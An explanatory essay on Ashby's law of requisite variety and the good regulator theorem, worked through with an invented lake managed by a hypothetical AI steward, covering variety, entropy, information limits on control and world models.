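# Requisite variety, the good regulator theorem and AI stewardship of complex systems

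## Regulation, variety, models and the health of a system

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Two of its best-known results concern regulation, which means keeping something within acceptable bounds despite outside disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out the law of requisite variety, under which the range of responses available to a regulator limits what it can achieve. Roger Conant and Ashby (1970) tied regulation to knowledge in a paper whose title states their conclusion, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Both results bear on whether an AI could keep a fishery, a power grid or an economy healthy, and on what it would need to do so.

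### The parts of a regulation problem

A heated room illustrates all the parts of regulation. An opened window or a cold night is a disturbance, an event that would push the temperature out of its acceptable range if nothing counteracted it. The thermostat is the regulator, the part that selects responses, and it has two of them, heating on and heating off. The air, the walls and the radiator make up the regulated system. The disturbance and the response together produce an outcome, here a temperature. Temperature is also the room's one essential variable. Ashby used that term mainly for animals, whose essential variables are the quantities, such as blood volume, that must stay within limits for the animal to survive.

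To explain how to judge a regulator, Ashby imagined a buyer choosing between two water-baths. The buyer exposes both to similar disturbances for a day and then compares their temperature records. The better bath has a nearly flat record, from which nobody could work out what heat or cold had reached it. Some defences against disturbance are passive, like a tortoise's shell, while others are active, like a fencer without armour who watches the opponent and parries each thrust. Ashby was mainly interested in active defence, which depends on information about what is coming. An AI in charge of a complex system would mostly have to rely on this kind of defence.

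The running example from here on is an invented lake among farms, where some forty households fish for a living. It has a steward, meaning a regulator that tries to keep a many-part system healthy rather than maximise one quantity taken from it. The lake has four essential variables: the clarity of the water, the oxygen dissolved in it, the fish stock, and the income of the fishing households. Disturbances include rain that washes fertiliser off the fields, a heatwave, a fish disease and a fall in the price of perch. The steward can set catch quotas, open or close a sluice, run pumps that blow air into the deep water, and pay farmers to leave a strip of land unploughed along the shore. The regulated system is everything those measures act on, including the households. Unlike the thermostat, the steward has essential variables that conflict, since a low quota protects the fish stock but cuts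 incomes.

### Variety and entropy

Ashby defines the variety of a set as either the number of distinguishable elements in it or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. The thermostat's two responses have a variety of two, or 1 bit. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. Bits are convenient because the varieties of independent things can be added instead of multiplied. If an inspector marks each of the lake's four essential variables as inside or outside its limits, each mark carries 1 bit, and the lake can show 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, or 4 bits. Only one of these patterns is wholly acceptable. An inspector who graded each variable from one to ten would count 10,000 patterns in the same lake, or about 13.3 bits, so a figure for variety means little until someone has decided which differences count.

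The parts of a real system seldom vary independently. Algae that cloud the water also use up its oxygen when they rot. If clarity and oxygen always failed together, only eight of the sixteen patterns could occur, and 3 bits would be enough to describe the lake. Ashby called such a reduction a constraint. His example is a set of British traffic lights, whose three lamps could show eight combinations but show only four. He emphasised constraints in the book because anyone who finds one can usually take advantage of it. The lake's managers, for example, might watch the colour of the water and buy fewer oxygen probes.

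Variety counts the possibilities and leaves out how often each of them occurs. Entropy, which Ashby took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, brings the probabilities in. For a set of outcomes with probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose that at the end of summer the lake is clear in half of all years, cloudy in a quarter, green with algae in an eighth and short of oxygen in an eighth. The clear outcome contributes ½ × 1 bit to the entropy, the cloudy outcome ¼ × 2 bits, and the other two ⅛ × 3 bits each. The entropy is therefore 1¾ bits, less than the 2 bits it would be if all four outcomes were equally likely. If the lake were clear every year, the entropy would be zero.

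Entropy would also be zero if the lake were green every year, because it measures how spread out the outcomes are, not whether they are good. Ashby therefore listed two requirements for a thermostat: it must hold the temperature within close limits, and those limits must be the desired ones. In 1970, however, Conant and Ashby defined successful regulation as the lowest possible entropy of outcomes. They chose entropy because it applies even where people can classify outcomes but cannot measure them on a scale, as with the species of fish in a trawl, one of their examples. By this definition alone, a steward that kept the lake green every year would be successful.

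### Policies and world models

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given its goal and what it has observed. "Start the air pumps when the oxygen reading in the deep water falls below five milligrams per litre" is a small policy. A world model estimates how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action. For the lake, it might estimate a 70% chance of a clear July and a 30% chance of an algal bloom if the steward closes the sluice after a wet spring.

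The rule for the pumps contains no visible estimate of this kind, although the person who wrote it probably had one in mind. The good regulator theorem seems to settle whether a steward could run entirely on such rules, but people still argue over whether it does. They disagree partly because of the word "model", which Conant and Ashby used to mean a mapping from the events in the system to the regulator's responses, which is much less than a set of forecasts.

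### Acceptable now and already lost

Someone has to choose which states of the lake count as acceptable, and these states form the good set. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which reworks the 1970 result, gives the example of a thermostat whose good set is every state with a temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C. The paper treats the good set as something an observer imposes, like a designer's specification for a robot, and not as a physical property of the system. For the lake, let the good set be every state in which a white disc is visible two metres down, the deep water holds at least five milligrams of oxygen per litre, the fish stock is at least 400 tonnes and each household earns a living wage. The lake and these limits are invented, and a birdwatcher and a fishing co-operative would probably set different limits.

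A state in the good set can still lead to states outside it. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set as a non-empty subset of the good set that the regulator and its environment never leave once they are in it. They call an agent a good regulator if at least one such set exists.

Phosphorus shows why the regulating set can be the smaller of the two. Phosphorus from fertiliser feeds algae, and some of it settles in the mud and later comes back into the water. Suppose that the lake stays within all its limits as long as the water holds no more than 50 units of phosphorus, and that the steward can remove ten units a year. Mud with a small store releases ten units a year, which the steward can just match. Mud with a large store releases twenty, and has enough to go on doing so for decades. Leave storms aside, assume that the small store never grows, and start both lakes with 25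 units in the water:

| | This year | Next year | Year after | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small store in the mud | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Large store in the mud | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |

Both lakes are in the good set this year. The second will leave that set in the third year whatever the steward does, so its present state belongs to no regulating set. A fish stock can be in the same position if it weighs well over 400 tonnes but consists of old fish whose young have stopped surviving. Catches and incomes look healthy until the old fish are gone.

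The four essential variables don't distinguish the two lakes this year. To tell them apart, someone has to know that the mud matters and take a core of it, even though the mud is not among the variables the steward must keep within limits. Whether a lake can be saved also depends on the steward and its equipment. A steward able to remove twenty units a year would hold the second lake at 25 units indefinitely, starting from the same state in which the weaker steward lost it.

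Virgo and colleagues define both sets over the joint states of the regulator and its environment, so the regulator's condition counts too. For example, a lake whose air pumps are about to run out of fuel is in a different state from the same lake when the pumps have full tanks. Their definition requires only that the agent can stay within the limits from some starting states, so an agent may meet it without being able to rescue the system from any other state. They also work with deterministic systems, where nothing happens by chance and the weather has to count as part of the environment's state. A real steward would have to settle for staying within the limits with high probability.

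### Limits and maxima

Keeping four variables within limits is a different task from making one quantity as large as possible. A manager told to maximise this year's catch would fish the lake out. One told to maximise the average yearly catch over several decades would spare the breeding stock, but would still have reason to sacrifice anything else for more fish. If carp thrive in murky water, the manager would let the water turn murky. If two large boats catch more than forty small ones, the forty households would have to find other work.

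Inside the limits, a steward has no such reason. Stocks of 450 tonnes and 600 tonnes are both acceptable, and the extra 150 tonnes do not make up for a shortage of oxygen. The limits do not determine which of the many acceptable states to prefer, or which variable to sacrifice when the steward cannot protect all four. A manager could combine the two tasks by maximising the catch subject to the limits, but would then tend to run the lake close to whichever limit restricted the catch most.

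### From Ashby's hospital to AI stewards

Ashby came to the subject from medicine. He was director of research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester, when he wrote his 1956 book, and in its preface he said his purpose was to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism. He later moved to the University of Illinois, where Conant worked in the department of information engineering in Chicago. By 1970 people were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flows of money between banking centres, mostly in the hope that a model might help. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that regulation requires a model. They proved this only for the simplest of the most successful regulators, which is a narrower result than their title states. Conant later collected Ashby's papers in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). In *Requisite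 Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield has since reread the 1970 article using modern information theory and described today's research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics.

The hope that AI might help look after large systems now appears mostly as a principle for the people who build and govern AI. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) ask that the development and use of AI "promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". One of their criteria is respect for planetary boundaries, which are limits on the state of the whole Earth, like the limits on the lake's oxygen. By the count they cite, the world has already crossed six of the nine. They also want fair access to AI tools without concentrations of power, and AI that supports social cohesion and trust. In the preprint *Constraining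 the Technosphere*, Rogers makes a related complaint that the usual ways of training AI models take human preferences as the main target and treat the integrity of the biosphere as a secondary constraint.

The worry about single measures also applies at a larger scale. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025), a summary of the Earth alignment proposal, gives the example of smarter logistics, which may cut emissions per delivery but increase total harm because cheaper deliveries allow more consumption. The proposal is primarily for governments, international organisations, companies and investors. They would remain the regulators, and AI would be partly their tool and partly a disturbance.

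Ashby's law and the theorem concern an AI steward in a stronger sense, an AI system that acts as the regulator, reading the lake's instruments and setting the quota and the sluice itself. How wide a range of actions would it need to meet the disturbances that reach the lake? What would it have to know about the water, the mud and the forty households, and in what form? What dangers would arise if it could both act on all of these and predict how they would respond?

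## The view that a steward needs a response for every kind of disturbance

The law of requisite variety supports the view that a steward can keep the lake within its limits only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances that reach the lake, and that skill cannot make up for a shortage of responses. Ashby argued for the law in chapter 11 of his 1956 book, where he briefly set regulation aside to describe a game.

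### Ashby's table game

The game has two players and a table of letters that both can see. D, who stands for the disturbance, chooses a row. R, who stands for the regulator, knows which row D has chosen and then chooses a column. The letter where the row and the column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. The simplest of the tables looks like this:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
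| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force a *b* every time, or a *c*. In the book's next table, which has five rows and four columns, R can always get an *a*, can get a *b* only in some rows, and can never get a *c* because the table doesn't contain one.

Tables differ so much that hardly any rule covers them all, so Ashby left out those that make R's task too easy. In one of his exercises, a butler knows that a guest is coming to dinner but not which guest. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough for the three guests, because sherry suits both men. In the game's table, the sherry column contains the same outcome in two rows, so R can give one reply to two disturbances. The law in its basic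 form applies to tables where no column contains the same outcome twice.

For such tables there is a short proof. Suppose the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and R's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible. Any particular outcome occurs at most once in each column, so R can produce it in at most *c* rows. Since every row has to end in some outcome, *r* rows need at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With nine rows and three columns, for example, R might get the letter *k* in three rows by using a different column each time, but R would then need a second letter for the fourth row and at least three letters for the whole table.

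Measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. If *V*(D), *V*(R) and *V*(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

*V*(E) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R).

Ashby wrote that "variety can destroy variety", meaning that for a given set of disturbances, only more variety in the responses can lower this minimum.

### A lake with one sluice

Suppose three things can vary on the lake each year. The spring is wet or dry, the summer brings a heatwave or doesn't, and a fish disease breaks out or doesn't. Each is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, so there are eight equally likely disturbances, or 3 bits. The steward can only open or close the sluice, so it has two responses, or 1 bit. After a wet spring, an open sluice flushes out the fertiliser and keeps the water clear, while a closed one leaves it green with algae. After a dry spring, a closed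 sluice keeps the lake full and clear, while an open one drains it until waves stir up the mud and turn the water brown. A heatwave takes oxygen out of the deep water, and disease cuts the fish stock, whatever the position of the sluice.

| Disturbance | Sluice open | Sluice closed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | brown | clear |
| Wet | clear | green |
| Dry, heatwave | brown, low oxygen | clear, low oxygen |
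| Wet, heatwave | clear, low oxygen | green, low oxygen |
| Dry, disease | brown, few fish | clear, few fish |
| Wet, disease | clear, few fish | green, few fish |
| Dry, heatwave, disease | brown, low oxygen, few fish | clear, low oxygen, few fish |
| Wet, heatwave, disease | clear, low oxygen, few fish | green, low oxygen, few fish |

Neither column contains the same outcome twice. A steward that always matches the sluice to the spring keeps the water clear every year, but four outcomes remain: clear water alone, clear water with low oxygen, clear water with few fish, and clear water with both problems. Eight divided by two is four, and 3 bits minus 1 bit is 2 bits, so under the law even a cleverer steward could do no better with the same sluice. Only the first of the four outcomes is acceptable, and it occurs in one year out of four.

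The same game covers disturbances that arrive together, because one row of the table can stand for a whole combination. Ashby mentions a cyclist who has to deal with traffic and gusts of wind at once, and a railway signalman who could easily handle each train by itself but has to handle them as a pattern. The number of combinations grows quickly, since ten independent events that may or may not happen make 1,024 rows. The steward would not need 1,024 prepared plans, though. Ten two-position controls also have 1,024 combined settings, and if each control deals with one event, the steward can set them one at a time.

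### Entropy, buffering and Shannon's correction channel

Ashby proved the law again with entropies, to take account of how often each disturbance comes. Write H(D|R) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for somebody who knows the response, and read the other terms in the same way. The rule against repeats in a column becomes the condition that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). In condensed form, the proof is

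H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The first step holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, make anyone less certain about the outcome. The second step is the condition itself. The last step holds because H(R) + H(D|R) and H(D) + H(R|D) are two ways of writing the joint entropy of disturbance and response. The minimum is lowest when the disturbance completely determines the response. Then H(R|D) is zero, and

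H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

A steward that set the sluice by tossing a coin would have one bit of entropy in its responses, but H(R|D) would also be one bit, so the two would cancel and the steward would achieve nothing.

Some disturbances do no harm even if the regulator always does the same thing, as the tortoise's shell shows. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome occur up to *k* times in a column. One outcome can then take care of *k* times as many rows as before, and the minimum falls by log₂ *k* bits. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from an online reference work on cybernetics, attributes the reduction to buffering and writes the law as

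*V*(E) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R) − *K*.

The lake's steward could add some buffering by running the air pumps every summer without checking the weather. If the pumps keep the deep water above its oxygen limit in both hot and cool summers, each outcome occurs twice in a column, *K* is 1 bit, and the minimum falls to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two outcomes remain, clear water with enough fish and clear water with too few. The steward no longer needs to know about heatwaves, but pays more for electricity.

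The law is also closely related to Shannon's tenth theorem in communication theory. The theorem concerns a noisy telephone or telegraph line with a helper who sees both the message sent and the message received, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. If the main line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random, the corrections need about 81 bits a second, because the helper has to identify which digits are wrong. A second line with less capacity will leave some errors uncorrected. In Ashby's comparison, the noise corresponds to the disturbance, the second line to the regulator, and the message to an outcome that never changes and so has zero entropy. A regulator's capacity to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*,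 recalled that he had noticed the connection only after finding the law in his work on biology. He wrote the paper to explain the connection and explore what it implies for systems too complex to regulate completely.

### What a regulator has to find out

Seen as a channel, a regulator needs something to transmit. The quantity H(R) − H(R|D) in Ashby's proof is the mutual information between disturbance and response, written I(D;R), which measures in bits how much one can learn about either from the other. With this substitution, the law reads

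H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, treated mutual information, under its older name of transinformation, as central to regulation. He described the source of disturbances as the regulator's opponent and derived several relations between successful regulation and the information the two share. A response counts only to the extent that it depends on what the opponent has done.

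Suppose the steward has to set the sluice from a forecast of the spring's rain that is right three times out of four. The sluice still has two positions, but its position now carries only about 0.19 bits of information about the spring, so the entropy of the outcomes cannot fall below about 2.81 bits. It comes to 3.06 bits, slightly more than the 3 bits it would be if the sluice were always open, because the mistakes now turn the water green in some years and brown in others. The law limits only the entropy, not the number of bad years, and the forecast is still well worth having because it gives clear water in three years out of four instead of one in two.

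Conant also distinguished regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the error it has already produced. A thermostat responds to error, because it switches the heating on after the room has cooled. He showed that error-controlled regulators work by exploiting constraints in the sequence of disturbances. A cold night lasts for hours, so a slight chill now is evidence of more cold to come. The lake's rule for starting the air pumps at a low oxygen reading works for a heatwave that builds over weeks, but would help little if a slurry tanker overturned beside the shore.

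In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit on what information can do for a controller. They started from the unknown state of the system, X, and compared two ways of controlling it. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like somebody pulling a hand brake, while a closed-loop controller C first measures the state and then chooses an action. Let ΔH_open be the largest reduction of entropy that an action can achieve without looking. For a closed-loop controller, the reduction satisfies

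ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Each bit the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one further bit of entropy from the system. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller paper by Touchette and Lloyd, shows why by treating a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop controllers, each responsible for the states that fit one reading. The reading reduces uncertainty about the state by I(X;C) on average. The action for that reading can then remove at most ΔH_open, and pooling the results across readings can only add uncertainty back.

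Their smallest example is a system in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, flipping without looking achieves nothing. A controller that looks gains one bit of information and can put the system in state 0 every time. It would not need to look if it had an action that forced the system into state 0 from either state. Such actions play the same role here as buffering does in Ashby's law. Leaving the lake's pumps running all summer is one example.

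The bound is stricter for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. Touchette and Lloyd calculated it for the logistic map, an equation that biologists also use as a simple model of how an animal population changes from one generation to the next. If errors double at every step, a controller whose available actions all have this effect must gather at least one bit of information per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. If a fish stock behaved this way, its steward would have to keep surveying it, however good the first survey was.

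The inequality covers a single measurement followed by a single action. According to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), physicists have since obtained similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions, and it applies its own version of the theory to reducing the drag of turbulent flow along a wall. Delvenne and Sandberg's extension matters for stewardship because a cost function, unlike entropy, can distinguish a green lake from a clear one.

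### What the law would require of an AI

No advance in AI can overturn the law of requisite variety, because it is a mathematical fact about tables of disturbances, responses and outcomes. Ashby compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and said that it "owes nothing to experiment". An AI system that looks after the lake therefore needs a response for every kind of disturbance.

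One of his exercises shows how badly equipped a regulator can be. A general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring him reports, each transmitting 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the enemy's variety. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so even with complete reports he could answer less than 4% of the enemy's variety. A genius with the same signallers and working hours would face the same limits.

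An AI steward would need sensors for whatever threatens the essential variables and for the present state of the system. Ashby describes a signalman in fog who knows the fog has come but can't find out where the trains are. The steward would also need actions that differ in their effects, since three switches that all start the same pump count as one response. It would have to act in time, because in the basic game R moves before the outcome begins to take shape, as a mouse has to reach its hole before the cat's claws strike. If an algal bloom takes a week to develop and a committee takes three weeks to approve the pumps, they will start too late to count as a response. The steward's actions would also have to reach the part of the system that is disturbed, because a pump at the northern end may do nothing for the southern basin.

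General intelligence does not supply these things by itself. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper that applies cybernetics to agents built on language models, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the variety of an agent's possible outputs from the variety of its internal states. An agent needs a good internal picture of its surroundings to choose the right tool, and enough tools to act on that picture, so the smaller of the two varieties limits what it can do. Larger models can increase both, but Wang and colleagues argue that a larger model cannot fully make up for restrictions in the agent's set of actions or in the structure of its working memory.

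Intelligence helps most when the equipment can be used flexibly. As the same paper points out, an agent that can combine and order its tools flexibly may have more effective responses than one with more tools but fixed ways of using them. A capable steward might infer the state of the deep water from surface temperature and wind, but it could not recover information that none of its sensors captures. It might also order a second pump or persuade farmers to spread less fertiliser. It would then have more variety than its designers gave it, but the extra would come from the pump and the farmers' consent.

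A steward may also have a response that it is not prepared to use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists requisite variety as one of its four requirements. The paper is mainly about how people might lose control through AI, but the definition applies equally to an AI in charge of a system. Requisite variety, as the paper uses the term, includes the controller's power to intervene, how often it can intervene, its reaction time, its reach, and whether its decision-making will use all the power it has. A steward with the authority to close the fishery may never do so if its training or instructions make it avoid conflict with the households, and the fish disease would then spread unchecked.

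The entropy form of the law reflects this difference. A sluice with two positions has a variety of 1 bit, however rarely the steward moves it. If the steward closes it in only one year out of ten, the entropy of its responses is about 0.47 bits, and it can remove no more than that much disturbance. An inspector would therefore have to study what an AI steward did under many different disturbances to find out how much variety it really has, because a list of its tools would show only the upper limit.

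### Objections to the law

Variety depends on which differences someone chooses to count, so a critic may object that the law's figures are arbitrary. Splitting "heatwave" into ten grades adds many rows to the table without changing the lake. But if one pump setting deals with all ten grades, the same outcomes recur within a column, and the term for buffering offsets the added rows. The objection has more force when people care only whether the lake is acceptable. The sluice table then has just two outcomes, and "not acceptable" occurs seven times in each column. With *k* equal to seven, the minimum drops below zero and the inequality no longer limits anything, although a steward with only a sluice still fails in three years out of four.

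A simpler count avoids the problem. Suppose there are *N* disturbances, and no single response gives an acceptable outcome for more than *m* of them. A steward then needs at least *N*/*m* responses to succeed against them all. In the sluice table, each position is acceptable in only one row, so a steward limited to responses as specific as these would need eight. If the pumps run all summer, each position is acceptable in two rows and the number falls to four. The butler needs at least 3/2 drinks, which in practice means two. On this count, a "kind" of disturbance is a group that one response can deal with. The groups depend on the good set, so the birdwatcher and the fishing co-operative could need different numbers of responses for the same lake.

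Requisite variety is also necessary but not sufficient for control. A steward that could choose among a hundred catch quotas would have 6.6 bits of variety, more than twice the 3 bits of the disturbances, and still could do nothing about a heatwave. Ashby assumed in his proof that the table of outcomes is as favourable as possible to the regulator, which is seldom true of real tables. Later multi-scale versions of the law deal with a related failure, in which a regulator has many responses but all are too small or too local. Touchette and Lloyd similarly call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control and say that control requires more. Comparing varieties can therefore show that a proposed steward will fail, but a favourable comparison is no evidence that it will succeed.

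A harsher critic, Dewhurst (1991), called the law "a limited tautology" in *The Status of Requisite Variety*. He argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it and may overlook good designs for controllers. Ashby had already conceded that the law is not empirical and hardly needs stating in simple cases: a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and light needs a camera with twenty settings. He thought it became useful in large systems, where intuition fails. But his own large example shows how much the result depends on how the system is described. He concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This follows if the regulator is one man, but the figure is far larger if the regulator includes the ministries and the police, and the law does not determine whom to include.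 Dewhurst's warning about missed designs is also fair, at least against those who forget about buffering. A planner who looked only for more responses might never think of planting reeds along the shore to catch the fertiliser in every kind of weather.

Only events that threaten the essential variables count as disturbances, so a regulator does not have to be as complex as the whole system it regulates. The belief that it does is the most common misreading, and Wang and colleagues come close to it when they require an agent's variety to be at least as great as that of its environment. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. To defend itself, it has to take in 10 bits a second about them, whatever else is happening in the meadow, and its optic nerve can carry 2,000 bits a second. Most of what happens in the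 lake, such as one harmless species of plankton replacing another, likewise needs no response. A steward can also reduce what reaches it, which the management theorist Stafford Beer called attenuation.

A bacterium appears to get by with even less. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes how a bacterium finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complex environment with only two actions, moving about at random more or doing so less. Repetition explains part of its success, because ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences. This is another reason a regulator's speed matters as much as the number of its controls. The bacterium also has an easier standard to meet than the forty households, who have only one lake. Its two actions are usually enough, and when they fail for one bacterium, millions of others carry on.

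A steward that doesn't have to respond to every disturbance still has to know which ones it can ignore. The phosphorus in the lake's mud looked harmless until it began returning to the water. Telling which disturbances are harmless requires knowing how the lake works, and Conant and Ashby took Conant's 1969 results as a hint that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation.

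## The view that a steward must contain a model of what it tends

Conant and Ashby set out to prove that regulation requires a model. If it does, an engineer planning traffic control for an airport can begin with a model without worrying that the work will be wasted, and anyone studying the brain knows that it must model its surroundings to keep the organism alive. Conant and Ashby allowed that a model could be built deliberately or could develop unnoticed as the regulator improved. An AI steward that learned by trial and error would acquire its model, if it had one, in the second way.

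### The theorem of 1970

The theorem concerns a set S of states of the system, a set R of responses and a set Z of outcomes. A state and a response together determine one outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator is defined by p(R|S), the probability of each response in each state. When a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, for example, S covers the flight of the bird and the behaviour of the gun, R covers the events in the hunter's brain, and Z contains the hits and misses. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z).

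"Model" was harder to define. A table-top copy of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model, and so is a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains. A map of an underground railway keeps only the connections between stations. Conant and Ashby found no natural point at which such examples stop being models, and they conceded that one could make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definitions. They settled on a mapping, which is a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows such a rule, h: S → R. If the system and the regulator both react to the same input *i*, and σ(*i*) and ρ(*i*) are their reactions, then

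ρ(*i*) = h(σ(*i*)) for every input *i*.

Anyone who knows h and sees what the system does can therefore work out what the regulator does.

### The proof on a three-state lake

Suppose the spring is dry, average or very wet, each with probability one third, and the steward can close the sluice, half open it or open it fully.

| Spring | Closed | Half open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | clear | brown | brown |
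| Average | green | clear | clear |
| Very wet | green | green | clear |

A steward might close the sluice after a dry spring and open it after a very wet one. After an average spring, it might toss a coin to decide whether to close the sluice or half open it. The lake would then be clear with probability 5/6 and green with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcomes would be 0.65 bits.

Conant and Ashby's lemma rules out this steward as optimal. It states that in any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator ever uses lead to the same outcome. To prove it, suppose that a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the overall probabilities of the two outcomes, with *p*₁ at least as large as *p*₂. Now change the regulator slightly, so that a small probability Δ moves from the rarer outcome to the commoner one. As Δ grows,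 the entropy changes at the rate

log₂ [(*p*₂ − Δ) / (*p*₁ + Δ)],

which is negative because the fraction is less than one. The change has lowered the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. On the lake, the steward should stop closing the sluice after average springs. If it always half opens the sluice instead, the water is clear every year and the entropy is zero.

The lemma still allows a steward to choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. After an average spring, half opening the sluice and opening it fully both give clear water, so a steward that tosses a coin between them also achieves zero entropy. But it would get the same outcomes if it always chose the same one. Fixing the choice in this way for every state gives a regulator with exactly one response per state, which is the mapping h, and this completes the proof.

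The steward with the harmless coin is just as successful as the one without it, yet it doesn't follow a mapping from states to responses. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such regulators and called them "unnecessarily complex". The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state exactly and that the state and the response together determine the outcome, with no role for chance, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes clear.

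Mappings vary in how much they reveal about the system. If the steward half opens the sluice after average springs, a visitor can tell from the sluice which of the three springs the lake has had. If it opens the sluice fully after both average and very wet springs, the visitor can tell only whether the spring was dry. Both stewards are optimal and equally simple. If the table had one setting that suited every spring, even a steward that never moved the sluice would be optimal, and critics object that this is no model at all. The later results discussed below require more of the regulator than success at one task.

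### Acting on the harm and acting on its cause

Conant and Ashby had in mind cause-controlled regulators, which respond to the cause of a disturbance, rather than error-controlled ones like the thermostat. A cow has both kinds. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When icy air meets the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools, so a thermometer in the brain shows the temperature rising without first falling. The brain centre that responds to cooled blood serves as a reserve.

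Conant and Ashby called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because it can never reduce the entropy of outcomes to zero, since the regulator has nothing to react to unless some variation gets through. A cause-controlled regulator, which responds to the disturbances themselves, can in principle be perfect.

The leftover variation gives a cow only a slight, brief chill, but it matters much more when the harm is irreversible. An error-controlled steward would start removing phosphorus from the water only after the white disc disappeared from view at two metres. By then the mud might hold the large store, which releases phosphorus faster than the steward can remove it. A cause-controlled steward would measure the fertiliser leaving the fields and pay farmers for unploughed strips while the store was still small. To do that, it would have to know that the mud stores and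 releases phosphorus years before the water changed.

Error control needs no list of causes, an advantage their verdict leaves out. A rule that starts the pumps when oxygen falls works whether the cause is a heatwave, rotting algae or something nobody has thought of. A cause-controlled steward without error control as a backup would have no defence against causes nobody foresaw. Setting the alarm well inside the acceptable range also helps, if the harm gives some warning and develops slowly enough. For gradual and reversible troubles, a good set of alarms may be all the steward needs. The case for a predictive model is strongest where the first visible error comes too late to correct.

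### A memory for tasks not yet known

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a repair of the theorem in a 2021 post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator first receives data about the system and stores a summary. It then receives one of many possible tasks and must choose its response using only the summary and the task. Suppose two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state of the system. If the possible tasks are varied enough, at least one of them calls for different responses in the two cases, so a regulator that stored the same summary for both would do worse than it could have. The smallest summary that serves every task therefore holds the probability of each state given the data. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that Wentworth also dropped the assumptions of perfect information and certain outcomes.

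This is a model in a much fuller sense than a mapping from springs to sluice positions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) calculated how much worse an agent does without one. In his version, the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and regret is the gap between its chance of winning and the best possible chance, divided by the best possible chance. His fifth theorem covers histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets.

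The two lakes from the first section look the same this year but have different amounts of phosphorus in the mud. Somebody took a core from each last winter. A steward bets on whether each lake will still be clear in three years under its current management, and the chance that it will is 90% for one lake and 10% for the other. A steward that remembers the cores can win 90% of its bets on either lake. A steward whose memory treats the two lakes as the same has to bet the same way on both, so it will win half of its bets on average. Its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44, which is exactly the minimum given by the theorem.

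The minimum shrinks when the forgotten difference matters to a smaller share of the bets. If only one bet in a hundred concerns the mud, a steward that has forgotten the cores may have an average regret of less than half a per cent. A steward can therefore score well on average and still be ignorant of whatever the tasks seldom test.

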